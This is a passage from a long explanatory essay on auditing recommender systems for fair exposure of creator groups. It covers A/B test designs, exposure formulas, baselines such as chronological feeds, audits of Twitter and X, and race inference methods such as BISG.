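*A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (Nandy et al., 2021) proposes a version with larger test groups, which chooses at random when items compete for the same place. Wang and Ba object that this can put the new model at a disadvantage. If the new model applies to 5% of creators and the old model to 95%, few of the 5%'s items will reach the high places that the new model would give them. Wang and Ba's own design gives the smaller group a better chance of getting the places its model assigns. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) proves that this family of designs is unbiased when the system has no feedback loops, but most recommendation systems have them because they learn from their own results.

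Another approach is to split both creators and viewers, so that viewers in each arm see only creators in the same arm. Kwai tested its new system this way. The split prevents creators in different arms from competing, but it gives viewers fewer creators to choose from.

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of isolating groups of viewers and creators at Snap without changing the ranking. Two arms each had 10% of viewers, but one had 70% of creators and the other had 10%. In the arm with fewer creators, viewing time on new or little-known posts was 12.3% lower, and viewers finished 19.0% fewer of these posts. In an arm with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time on these posts was 29.8% lower. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large, but tests of creators often concern new posts.

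To estimate how large an arm must be, Shen and colleagues used the formula

loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where p is the share of creators that viewers can still see. The number α describes how exceptional the best matches are. The lower it is, the more viewers lose when the choice shrinks. The Snap data gave an α of 14.9 for viewing time, so keeping the loss to 5% would require 0.95^14.9, or 47%, of creators in each arm. The company could run only one such test at a time. For finished posts α was 9.2, which would require 62% in each arm, and two arms of that size don't fit. The formula may be optimistic for small arms, since it predicted a 21.3% loss of viewing time in the 2% arm.

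Wang and Ba reject this design because neither viewers nor creators experience the normal product, which they think makes valid conclusions impossible. That seems too strong for most purposes, since both arms have the same shortage of posts and much of its effect cancels out when a company compares them. But the objection is stronger for small groups. If an app has 2,000 Deaf creators, a 2% arm contains about 40 of them, and viewers who want their posts may soon have seen them all. Shen and colleagues recommend checking the supply of posts separately for each cluster of interests.

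Even a perfect creator-side test can miss a shift between groups if the company looks only at the average creator. In the earlier click example, A's gain and B's loss would cancel out in that average. Facebook's test detected a change because it measured how many sellers received any messages, but that figure would not show whether women had gained and men had lost. Analysts would have to split the sellers by gender, and the test would have less statistical power within each group than across all sellers.

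### Would optimization correct the ranking?

A defender of ordinary metrics can accept all of this and still argue that the problem will correct itself. If a ranking undervalues a group's posts, viewers see worse posts than they could, so the company loses engagement. Engineers trying to increase engagement will eventually find a better ranking, even if they never think about fairness.

VentureBeat's report on changes to LinkedIn's People You May Know, which suggests new connections, provides good evidence for this view. The feature had become increasingly biased towards frequent visitors, who supplied more of its training data. LinkedIn researchers Mazumder, Gupta and Agrawal say this tends to happen in products that rank content or suggest connections, because active users generate the data that accurate models need. LinkedIn changed the feature to represent qualified frequent and infrequent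 members equally. Infrequent members then received 5.44% more invitations and made 4.8% more connections, without a major effect on frequent members.

LinkedIn also lowered the ranking of people who already had many unanswered invitations. Members sent 1% fewer invitations, but visits by recipients rose 1% because fewer invitations went to celebrities who would never answer. Albert Cui, a senior product manager, said the company had expected some engagement metrics to fall but instead saw a net increase.

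Kwai had a similar experience with a new system that chose 200 likely viewers for each new video and controlled 2% of impressions. With the first version, 11.7% more new videos reached 1,000 impressions, and viewers' activity and watch time did not decline. Since the system supplied at most 200 viewers per video, the ordinary recommender must have found most of the audience once it had some data.

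These cases show that a fairer distribution can benefit a company, but not that companies will find it by optimizing engagement. LinkedIn's earlier system was already optimizing for connections and had not produced the gain. The company found it only after examining who was receiving invitations, and its managers had expected the change to reduce engagement. LinkedIn also defined the groups by how often people visited, so the result does not show that correcting a gender or racial gap would have the same effect. Cui said the company hoped to examine age, race and gender later.

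In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the self-correction argument. In their model, a viewer either clicks on a recommended item or looks elsewhere and may find something harmful. If viewers' tastes never change, the list that gets the most clicks also does the least harm, because every click keeps a viewer away from the harmful material. Adding a penalty for harm to the system's objective therefore doesn't change the best list. This no longer holds when recommendations can change viewers' tastes, and a system that ignores the change can do much more harm than necessary.

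The proof assumes that recommended items are always harmless. That may be reasonable for a site worried about what people find elsewhere, but representational harm comes from the recommendations themselves. If a feed is full of clips that demean a group, more clicks may mean more harm even if nobody's tastes change.

Bakhshi and colleagues' study is better evidence of self-correction when viewers dislike what they see. When Meta ranked videos partly by how likely viewers were to say in a survey that they would return for more, visits per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.36%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

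The survey asked only about videos that viewers had been shown, so it could not show whether they would have liked a creator the system had left out. A viewer who enjoys clips mocking a minority may say that he is very likely to come back for more. The study also did not measure effects on creators.

Optimization is most likely to help a group when the ranking predicts viewers' preferences poorly, as when it has too little data on the group or sends everyone to the same few accounts, and when viewers react soon enough for a test to detect it. It does not help when the predictions are accurate and the ranking still disadvantages the group. In the click example, B lost exposure because the change produced more clicks, so further optimization would leave B worse off.

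Facebook's experiment shows that both situations can arise in the same product. Moving as many as four items from new sellers out of the top 40 and into third to sixth place had no detectable effect on the number of messages. Choosing those items from the top 100 instead significantly reduced messages, and moving as many as six of them to the top reduced messages further. A company that wants to give new sellers that much exposure has to accept fewer messages, and it can't decide how many to give up by looking at engagement alone.

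## Exposure measures and the baselines they need

To decide how much engagement to give up for a group such as new sellers, a company has to know how much exposure the group gets and how much it ought to get. Researchers have good formulas for measuring the exposure a group gets. Deciding how much it ought to get requires a baseline, and two people who agree on every measurement can reach opposite verdicts if they choose different baselines.

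### Measuring a group's exposure

A system may put the same items in a different order each time, so the standard formula works with probabilities. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that the system puts item i in position j, and let vⱼ be the weight of that position. Singh and Joachims define the item's exposure as

Exposure(i) = Pᵢ₁v₁ + Pᵢ₂v₂ + … + PᵢₙVₙ, taken over all n positions

and a group's exposure as the average over its items:

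Exposure(G) = (1/|G|) × Σ Exposure(i), summed over all items i in group G

An item that appears in first place half the time and in sixth place the other half has an exposure of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68.

The result depends heavily on the position weights. On the job site described earlier, where three men rank just above three women, the usual logarithmic weights give the men 1.8 times the women's exposure. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which a viewer who has looked at one item goes on to the next with a fixed probability. With that probability set at 0.5, as in the paper's experiments, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the men in the same list get eight times the women's exposure.

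*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that an item that looks different from its neighbours draws more attention than expected for its position. An auditor who has no scrolling data should at least check whether the conclusion holds when the weights change.

### Rules for sharing exposure

The simplest rule requires every group to have the same average exposure. Singh and Joachims found that the job site could meet this rule while reducing the list's value to employers by only about 0.4%. But the rule ignores relevance. If only 1% to 3% of employers found the women suitable, it would still require the same mixture of men and women, so roughly every second applicant would be a poor match.

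Their second rule makes exposure proportional to relevance. It requires

Exposure(G₀) / U(G₀) = Exposure(G₁) / U(G₁)

where U is a group's average relevance. Dividing the left side by the right gives a ratio that equals 1 when the rule holds. For the sorted job list it is about 1.75, so the men get 75% more exposure than the women for the same amount of relevance.

A third rule makes clicks, instead of exposure, proportional to relevance. A click requires both exposure and relevance, so if relevance varies little within each group, clicks can be proportional to relevance only when the groups get nearly equal exposure. On the job site, the second rule would give the women 4% less exposure than the men, while the third would give them almost the same exposure.

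These rules can hold for groups while leaving individuals badly off, since one woman might take most of the women's exposure. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply proportionality to each person. No single list can achieve this, because two equally relevant people cannot both come first, so they add up attention and relevance over many lists. If Aᵢ is the total attention that person i has received and Rᵢ is their total relevance, both on the same scale, unfairness is

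Σ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|, summed over everyone in the lists

For each new request, the algorithm picks the order that most reduces this total without lowering the list's quality beyond a set limit. Two equally relevant applicants would take turns at the top. If every individual gets attention in proportion to relevance, every group does too.

Adding up over different kinds of request has a drawback, which Diaz and colleagues point out. The system can repay attention in the wrong place. A physicist whose videos got too little attention from physics fans might receive the balance from people looking for recipes. They therefore measure each kind of request separately, as an average over repeated lists, and propose that no item should expect more or less exposure than another item of the same relevance. To achieve this, the system has to shuffle items of equal relevance. The score is the squared distance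 between the exposure that each item gets and its target:

loss = Σ (εᵢ − εᵢ*)²

where εᵢ is the item's expected exposure and εᵢ* is the exposure it would get from an ideal system that put relevant items first and shuffled ties. If all six applicants on the job site count as suitable, and viewers go on to the next applicant with a probability of 0.5, each applicant's target is 0.33.

The result then depends on how finely the site grades relevance. If it grades applicants only as suitable or unsuitable, all six tie and the sorted list scores badly. If 0.78 and 0.77 are different grades, there are no ties, the ideal system produces the sorted list every time, and the women's low exposure exactly matches the target. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that their method will under-expose a group whose items tend to get lower grades, and they suggest using a different target then.

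A company can also train a model towards a group target. In one experiment, training a search model for equal group exposure raised its score on a combined measure of relevance and equality from 0.112 to 0.178. The groups were web pages sorted by PageRank, a measure of how well other pages link to them, so the result provides little evidence of how such training affects people.

### When the relevance scores are unfair

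Every rule that uses relevance assumes that the relevance scores are fair. Biega and colleagues explicitly assume that a system's scores are proportional to true relevance. Singh and Joachims assume that true relevance is known, but note that in practice companies estimate it from data such as clicks, which may be biased. They point to methods that correct for the extra clicks that high positions attract.

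Those methods do not correct for prejudice. Suppose men and women make equally good physics videos, but some viewers skip any video with a woman in it. At equal exposure, viewers click on 10% of the men's videos and 8% of the women's. Even after a perfect correction for position, the system will score the women's videos 20% lower. The second rule will then give them 20% less exposure, and the ratio meant to detect unfairness will be exactly 1.

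The 8% figure is correct as a forecast of clicks, and it is the women's true relevance if relevance means what viewers want. But the rule was meant to give creators what they have earned, which doesn't depend on other people's prejudice. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, puts "deserve" in quotation marks when it describes exposure based on relevance. Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention when an auditor suspects bias and cannot confidently correct for it, and also when the list is of election candidates.

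### One group and four verdicts

Suppose women are 40% of an app's creators and write 30% of its posts. Weighting each post by its author's follower count lowers their share of posts to 20%, because women have fewer followers than men. A chronological feed of posts from followed accounts would give women's posts 22% of impressions. The app's ranked feed gives them 24%.

| Baseline | Women's share | How the ranked feed's 24% compares | Verdict |
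|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | 40% | 40% lower | Suppressed |
| Posts | 30% | 20% lower | Suppressed |
| Posts weighted by followers | 20% | 20% higher | Elevated |
| Impressions in a chronological feed | 22% | 9% higher | Elevated |

The company can truthfully say that its ranking helps women, even though the average woman on the app gets less than half the exposure of the average man. "Suppressed" here means only that exposure is below the baseline, whether or not anyone intended it.

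The differences between the baselines are more informative than any one verdict. The drop from 40% to 30% means that women post about 36% less than men on average. The drop from 30% to 20% means that the average potential audience for a woman's post is about 42% smaller than for a man's. The rise to 22% would happen if women's followers opened the app more often or scrolled further. Ranking adds the last two points.

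Each baseline also rests on an assumption. Using women's share of creators means treating someone who posts once a year as entitled to as much exposure as someone who posts daily. Using their share of the country's population also means expecting the app to make up for women who never joined. Women's share of posts is the exposure they would get if the app shuffled all its posts, which Wu and colleagues call random exposure. This baseline rises with the number of posts women make, so they could raise it by posting every joke ten times.

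Follower counts are partly the product of earlier recommendations, so weighting by followers is less neutral than it looks, even if it seems more realistic. If the app suggested for years that people follow men, using this baseline means mistaking men's larger followings for the audience's own preference. The chronological feed has the same weakness. Women may also post less because the app gave their first posts no exposure, in which case even their share of posts is too low a baseline.

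These figures are not enough to calculate a relevance baseline. The company would also need to know how viewers respond to women's and men's posts at equal exposure, and the baseline could be above or below 24%.

### Changing one input

An auditor can compare a feed with what the same system would have shown if one input had been different, rather than with a count. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) recommend this in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* because a recommendation depends on the viewer's history and everyone else's data as well as on the algorithm, and an audit of the output alone cannot separate these influences. If somebody's Instagram feed contains nothing but dog videos, the algorithm may have pigeonholed them, or they may ignore everything else it offers.

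Reachability is the highest probability of seeing a given item that a viewer could achieve by changing a limited number of entries in their own history. If a physics fan could change any ten of her ratings and still have no chance of seeing a certain woman's videos, those videos are out of her reach. Stability is the largest change in a viewer's recommendations that a limited number of other users could cause by behaving differently while the viewer's own history stayed the same.

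Both measures deal with one viewer at a time, and Akpinar and colleagues leave group versions to future work. But the method could be applied to creators. An auditor could change only the name and photograph on an account and see whether its exposure changed. A company could retrain its model without the clicks of viewers who always skip women and see how much women's exposure rose. Wang and Singhal came close to the first test by comparing identical posts on Bluesky, though the people who posted them differed in many ways besides identity.

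Changing identity alone is a good test of whether a system responds to identity, but a system can pass it and still produce very unequal exposure. The language models that Pagan and colleagues tested favoured older authors without being told anyone's age. Swapping the age on a profile would barely have changed the ranking, so an auditor might have concluded that age didn't matter.

An auditor could also change the topic or dialect of the posts, but would then have to decide which of these are part of a person's identity and which are legitimate grounds for ranking. The retraining test is limited in practice because only the company can run it.

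### Twitter's chronological holdout

The chronological feed became the standard baseline for research on Twitter largely because the company kept one running. When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts on the old feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this holdout, which contained nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed.

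They counted how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given set on a given day. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Amplification was then

(share of the ranked group who saw a tweet from the set ÷ share of the holdout who did − 1) × 100%

A value of 0% means people in both groups were equally likely to see one of the tweets, and 100% means people with the ranked feed were twice as likely to see one.

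The main analysis covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries, from April to August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six of the countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Britain it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Germany showed no significant difference. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

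Yet when Huszár and colleagues calculated each politician's amplification separately, they found no significant association with party. The two results are compatible because the party measure counts each person once, even if they see several of the party's politicians. Suppose each party has two politicians, and ranking doubles the number of people who see each one from 100 to 200. In the first party, both politicians reach the same 100 people without ranking and the same 200 with it, so the party's amplification is 100%. In the second, both reach the same 100 people without ranking but two separate groups of 200 with it, so the party reaches 400 people and its amplification is 300%.

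Auditors studying a social group face the same choice. The number of people who see at least one woman physicist is the better measure if the complaint is that women are missing from feeds, while each woman's exposure is more useful if the complaint is about lost income.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) measured individual accounts' gains from ranking by subtracting the number of each account's tweets in people's chronological timelines from the number in their ranked ones. Elon Musk's account gained far more than any other. Subtraction gives most weight to accounts that were already prominent, since a rise from 1,000 appearances to 1,100 counts for more than a rise from 1 to 50.

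Algorithms still influenced what people in the holdout saw, because they got personalized suggestions of whom to follow and saw tweets shared by people with the ranked feed. Huszár and colleagues expected this to shrink the differences between the groups, so the true effects were probably larger than those measured. Twitter had also used the holdout to improve its ranking. The results are from 2020, before Musk bought Twitter, so they aren't evidence of which party X favours now.

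The study also did not report whether ranking favoured men or women. The researchers had the gender of many legislators from Wikidata but used it only to make sure their sample had not left women out. Twitter later used the holdout to study race by comparing US counties.

### Synthetic accounts on X

Outsiders without access to a company's holdout can compare the two feeds by creating their own accounts. Morosini, Cen and colleagues did this in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting just after polls opened in the US presidential election. They wrote 14 personas, using census and survey data to set each one's age, gender, location and political views, and gave each persona 80 accounts. For every post, they used the language model GPT-4o to select whether the account would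 like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

Each account had eight sessions a day, four on the ranked For You feed and four on the Following feed, which was still chronological. Together the accounts recorded more than 200,000 impressions. Amplification here is the percentage difference between a post type's share of For You and its share of Following.

| Type of post | Share of Following | Amplification in For You | 95% confidence interval |
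|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4% | −6.1% to +16.7% |

Toxic posts had the largest percentage increase, but only from 3.9% of posts to about 5.4%. Political posts rose by more in absolute terms, from 38% to about 43%. The average for toxic posts also hid a sharp difference between personas, with 80.3% amplification for left-leaning personas and no significant change for right-leaning ones.

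In the experiment's counterfactual test, a quarter of the accounts within each persona kept the original details, and the rest had one detail changed: age, gender or location. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the feeds had to come from X's response to those details. On average, the changes had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. But the effects differed significantly between personas and sometimes ran in opposite directions, so they cancelled out in the average. Of 252 separate effects, 26 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Morosini and colleagues treat this part as exploratory because each combination had only 20 accounts.

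The age and gender data covered only viewers. The team recorded each author's follower count, but not their gender, race or any other social group, so the study cannot show whether women's posts lost exposure when toxic posts gained it. The team also did not record whom the toxic posts insulted. If many of them attacked a particular minority, a 39% increase would matter a great deal to a representational audit, but someone would have to read the posts to check.

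The comparison has other limits. For You draws on posts from strangers as well as followed accounts, so the figures combine the effects of ranking with those of a larger pool of posts. The study's accounts were new, and the weeks around an election are not typical. The Following feed wasn't a neutral baseline either, because GPT-4o had picked the accounts to follow from a page of X's suggestions.

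### What auditors lose without a chronological feed

In November 2025 X began ranking the Following feed as well. Social Media Today reported that the feed sorted posts by predicted engagement and relevance unless the user changed the setting. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X* quotes Musk as saying that people could "still access unfiltered chronological". By February 2026 the option was missing from X's apps for accounts without a paid subscription, though it was still on the website, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026).

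An auditor who repeated the 2024 experiment without changing the setting would be comparing two ranked feeds, and would miss any effect the two rankings share. In the example above, suppose the newly ranked Following feed also gave women 24% of impressions. The comparison would show no amplification, although both feeds would be two points above the chronological figure. It would also show no difference if both feeds cut women's share to 15%.

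Researchers can still use synthetic accounts to compare ranked and chronological feeds properly, as long as X keeps the chronological setting on its website. Studies of real users are harder. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined which accounts gain visibility by using ranked and chronological feeds that earlier researchers had collected from the same people. If researchers now have to rely on people who sought out the chronological setting, their sample will probably differ from other users.

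One substitute is to rebuild a chronological feed from people's follow lists and the times of posts, but the researcher has to guess how far each person would have scrolled. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) needs less data. It simulates a chronological feed by making each followed account's exposure proportional to how much it posts. Since it has no follow lists, it counts a user as following an account if the user engaged with that account in the previous period. People can engage only with posts they have seen, so the baseline omits accounts that the ranking had already hidden, which is a serious flaw for an audit of suppression.

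A chronological feed can't serve as a baseline for posts from strangers, because it contains only posts from accounts the user follows. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, created a different baseline. During the 2024 election they ran 120 accounts on X, some following only left-leaning sources, some only right-leaning sources, and some a balanced mixture. Compared with the balanced accounts, X showed both the left- and right-leaning accounts more of the strangers who shared their politics and fewer of those who did not.

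This detects differences between audiences well, but it cannot detect an effect that is the same for every audience. If X showed women's posts less to left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced accounts alike, Ye and colleagues would find an amplification of zero.

X could avoid all these problems by keeping a random holdout group of users on a chronological feed, as Twitter did. The problems mainly affect outsiders, who have to use whatever settings the company offers.

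### Matching the baseline to the complaint

Most complaints imply a baseline, though the people making them seldom name it. If women say that switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one reduced their exposure, the right comparison is the chronological feed. By that comparison, they are mistaken in the example above.

A chronological feed is a poor baseline for a complaint of erasure because it reproduces every inequality in follower counts, and the complaint needs a baseline that reproduces less of the existing inequality. Women's share of posts is a better baseline, since it requires only exposure in proportion to the available material. Women's share of creators may be fairer if there is evidence that women post little because the app buried their earlier work.

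Testing whether the system penalizes women for being women requires a counterfactual in which only the creator's apparent gender changes. None of the four shares in the example can show such a penalty, because women could have fewer followers for many reasons.

For lost income, the natural baseline is relevance, since creators who claim to have lost money usually mean that they deserved more exposure than they got. The random-position test described earlier would measure relevance at equal exposure. The company then has to decide whether to count clicks lost to prejudice against the women, because that question can't be settled by measurement.

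If the complaint is that viewers get a false picture of the world, as with the image searches for "CEO", the right baseline is the share of women among actual chief executives, regardless of how many photographs of each sex the search engine has. This baseline makes more sense for a search that people use to learn about the world than for a comedy feed, which people don't use to find out who works as a comedian.

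The choice of baseline also affects the remedy. In the example, removing the ranking would reduce women's share of impressions from 24% to 22%. Raising that share to 30% would require the app to change whom it suggests people follow, or to rank women's posts higher than their predicted engagement alone would.

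## Measuring by group when group membership is unknown

To measure a group's exposure, an auditor has to know which creators belong to it. Most platforms can count the impressions each account received but don't know whether its owner is Black, a woman or Deaf. They can ask people, guess from names, faces or writing, use statistics about the places where people live, or rely on measures that ignore groups. Each option reduces privacy or accuracy, and often both.

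### Why the data are missing

Many companies have never asked users which groups they belong to, and some doubt that the law allows them to. *Awareness in Practice* (2019) describes US rules as inconsistent because they require some companies to collect sensitive data to guard against discrimination and forbid others from collecting it. For example, mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, while other lenders generally may not, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. In Europe, data protection law probably restricts collection, and it is unclear what exceptions exist for data gathered to check fairness, according to *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020).

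There are also good reasons not to hold such data. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, LinkedIn researchers Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) warn that somebody could identify individuals from group results, or later use the data to discriminate. These harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect.

Some people would rather not be counted. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute over whether the US census should have a Middle Eastern and North African category. Some people want the category because Arab Americans lose resources when the census undercounts them, while others fear that it would make surveillance easier.

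### Asking people

Asking people their group is the most respectful method, since they choose their own category and can refuse to answer. But most refuse or never get round to it. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity to the company, and *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), an earlier LinkedIn paper, notes that members may have misgivings about disclosing it.

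The members who answer also differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected estimates showed the right direction of bias, but the researchers could not calibrate its size and abandoned the method. A company might get more answers if a trusted third party held them and returned only group results. Xin and colleagues recommend considering this arrangement.

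Outside auditors in the United States often use voter records, which include race in a few states. The race data is also self-reported, but people provided it in order to vote, and few probably expected researchers to match it to their tweets.

### Guessing from names, faces and text

The usual way to estimate race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines a surname with an address:

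P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / the same product summed over all races

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. One of them lives in an area that contains four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The estimated probability that this person is Black is (0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or 73%.

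The method works only for categories in the census tables. LinkedIn's version uses six, and none is for people of Middle Eastern descent. The US government added such a category to its standard in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. The tables also don't link surnames to disability, so a company that wants to count Deaf creators will mostly have to ask them.

*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) surveys other methods. LinkedIn infers gender from first names and age from graduation dates. Airbnb has people judge a user's race from a name and photograph. Airbnb's method measures perceived race, which may differ from how users describe themselves. Perceived race is arguably the better measure when the concern is prejudice among viewers, who also see only a name and a face, but it is a poor measure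 of whether people who identify as members of a group are missing from feeds.

Guessing from text is harder. In the ranking experiment described earlier, Claude failed to recognize most of the Black authors.

All these methods put people into categories without asking them, which is itself one of the representational harms listed earlier. Where European data protection law applies, an inferred attribute may also count as personal data that requires consent. Imana and colleagues did not seek consent for their study because they had no way to contact the people in the voter records they used.

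### What wrong labels do

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 creators. The average exposure is 100 in A and 80 in B, and the labels are right for 85% of each group. The creators labelled A are 850 members of A and 150 of B, with an average exposure of 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 80 = 97. The creators labelled B average 83. The measured gap is 14, although the true gap is 20.

With two groups and random errors,

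measured gap = true gap × (a − b)

where a is the share of people labelled A who really belong to A, and b is the share of people labelled B who do. In this example the factor is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

Mislabelling shrinks the measured gap more when one group is small. If B makes up 10% of creators and the labels are still 85% accurate, most of the people labelled B belong to A, because A has so many more members to mislabel. The measured gap falls to about 7.

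An auditor who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation, dividing 14 by 0.7 to get 20 again. This works only if the errors are unrelated to exposure. Xin and colleagues showed what can happen when they are related, using the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postcode. By reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'.

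They then labelled the voters by first name, surname and area. Of those labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black. These labelling errors alone would have cut the gap to $1.71, but the measured gap was $3.42, larger than the true one. This is probably because the method tends to label residents of mostly Black postcodes as Black, and premiums also depend on postcode. A feed could produce the same distortion if posts from some places got more exposure for reasons unrelated to race.

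The problem remains when auditors use probabilities instead of firm labels. Everyone with the same surname and area gets the same probability, so the method cannot detect a difference between Black and white people who share both. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proves that such estimates can understate a disparity even when the probabilities are well calibrated. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) finds that BISG's errors are probably mostly systematic, so a larger sample would narrow the confidence interval without correcting most of the error.

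### Hidden skew in advertising

Imana and colleagues studied how labelling errors affect audits of advert delivery. In these audits, a researcher buys two adverts at the same time and aims both at the same audience, half Black and half white. If the platform shows one advert to a smaller proportion of Black people than it shows the other, the difference must come from its delivery algorithm, because market conditions and the mix of people online affect both adverts equally.

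To test the effect of guessing people's race, the researchers applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. They labelled a voter Black if the estimated probability exceeded 50%, the threshold Meta has used in its system for reducing bias in adverts. About 47% of the people labelled Black were white, and 14% of those labelled white were Black. By the formula above, error rates like these would make a gap of 20 appear to be about 7.

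The team then simulated adverts with known amounts of skew. With an audience of 10,000 and about 650 impressions per advert, the uncorrected audit missed skews of 8% to 26% that an audit using true race would have detected. At a skew of 8%, the algorithm showed an advert to Black people 8% less often than normal and to white people 8% more often. Larger audiences narrowed the range of missed skews. A stricter threshold also narrowed it, but excludes people whose names are not strongly associated with one race.

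Platforms give advertisers only the totals for each advert, so a researcher can't correct the labels person by person. Imana and colleagues use the totals to estimate how many mislabelled people saw each advert, then adjust the counts. In the simulations, this revealed skews that the labelling errors had hidden.

The correction assumes that the algorithm responds to people's true race and that the error rates are known exactly. It also treats the adjusted counts as observed data, which could make chance differences look significant. When there is no skew, labelling errors do not create false skew in this design, because they affect both adverts equally. A clear positive result from an uncorrected audit is therefore more trustworthy than a negative one.

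An audit of a single ranking lacks that protection. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) inferred the gender and race of people in the results recruiters see, and found minority groups under-represented near the top for many searches. It lists errors in these inferred labels among its limitations. If the errors were random, the true shortfall was probably larger than the measured one, but errors linked to location could have made the measured shortfall too large or too small.

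### LinkedIn's encrypted estimates

LinkedIn now uses BISG in a system designed to meet the privacy objections. One team computes each member's race probabilities, and a product team holds the ranking results. The two teams encrypt their data before combining them, and only group totals are decrypted. The system stores no member's race and deletes the estimates after each measurement. It also randomly changes about 5% of the self-reported answers, so nobody can be sure what a particular member said. These measures give strong protection against leaks and misuse, but encrypting the data doesn't mean that members agreed to have their race estimated.

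Osoba and colleagues report results for two ranking systems and found no significant racial difference in either. For the first, which ranks members, they took neighbours in the list from different groups and checked whether the lower one turned out to be more relevant. Testing all six census groups would have required enough neighbouring pairs for each of the 15 combinations of groups, so they merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared it with everyone else. This could hide a problem that affects only one of the three. For the second system, they compared the quality of recommendations that viewers in each of the six groups received.

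These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they may appear. Many members have names and addresses that fit several groups, and Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that such members pull measured gaps towards zero. Privacy laws also forced them to exclude residents of some US states. Neither test measured exposure, so a list sorted correctly by relevance passes the test of neighbours even if, as on the job site described earlier, tiny differences in relevance give one group far less attention.

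### Twitter's county audit

Belli and colleagues compared places, which let them avoid labelling individual users by race. They assigned tens of millions of Twitter users to the US counties where those users logged in most often, and took each county's racial composition from census data. The tweets dated from 1 to 9 September 2021, so the audit describes Twitter before Elon Musk bought it.

For each user they calculated

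normalized impressions = unique impressions / [(1 + tweets) × (1 + followers)]

A user with 999 followers who posted nine tweets and received 5,000 unique impressions would score 5,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 0.5. Users who scored above the US median counted as "amplified". Dividing by followers makes the baseline follower-weighted, which assumes that existing follower counts are fair.

The audit covered 3,099 counties. For each racial group, Belli and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the share of amplified users changed with the group's share of the population. They ran each regression twice, once weighting all counties equally and once giving more weight to counties with more Twitter users.

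| Population share | Weighting | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | By Twitter users | 0.0524 | 0.0322 to 0.0726 |
| Black | Equal | 0.0593 | 0.0358 to 0.0827 |
| White | By Twitter users | −0.1451 | −0.1609 to −0.1294 |
| White | Equal | −0.0660 | −0.0862 to −0.0458 |

In counties where the Black share of the population was ten percentage points higher, the share of users who were amplified was about half a point higher. The same increase in the white share was associated with a decrease of 0.7 to 1.5 points. The association between Black population share and visibility is statistically significant by the usual standard, since both confidence intervals exclude zero, although Belli and colleagues write that it is not. It is also very small, explaining less than 1% of the variation between counties.

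Even a strong association between counties would not establish how Twitter treated Black users. Suppose 10% of users in one county are Black and 40% in another, and that in both counties Black users are ten points less likely than others to be amplified:

| | Black users amplified | Other users amplified | All users amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| County with 10% Black users | 38% | 48% | 47% |
| County with 40% Black users | 46% | 56% | 52% |

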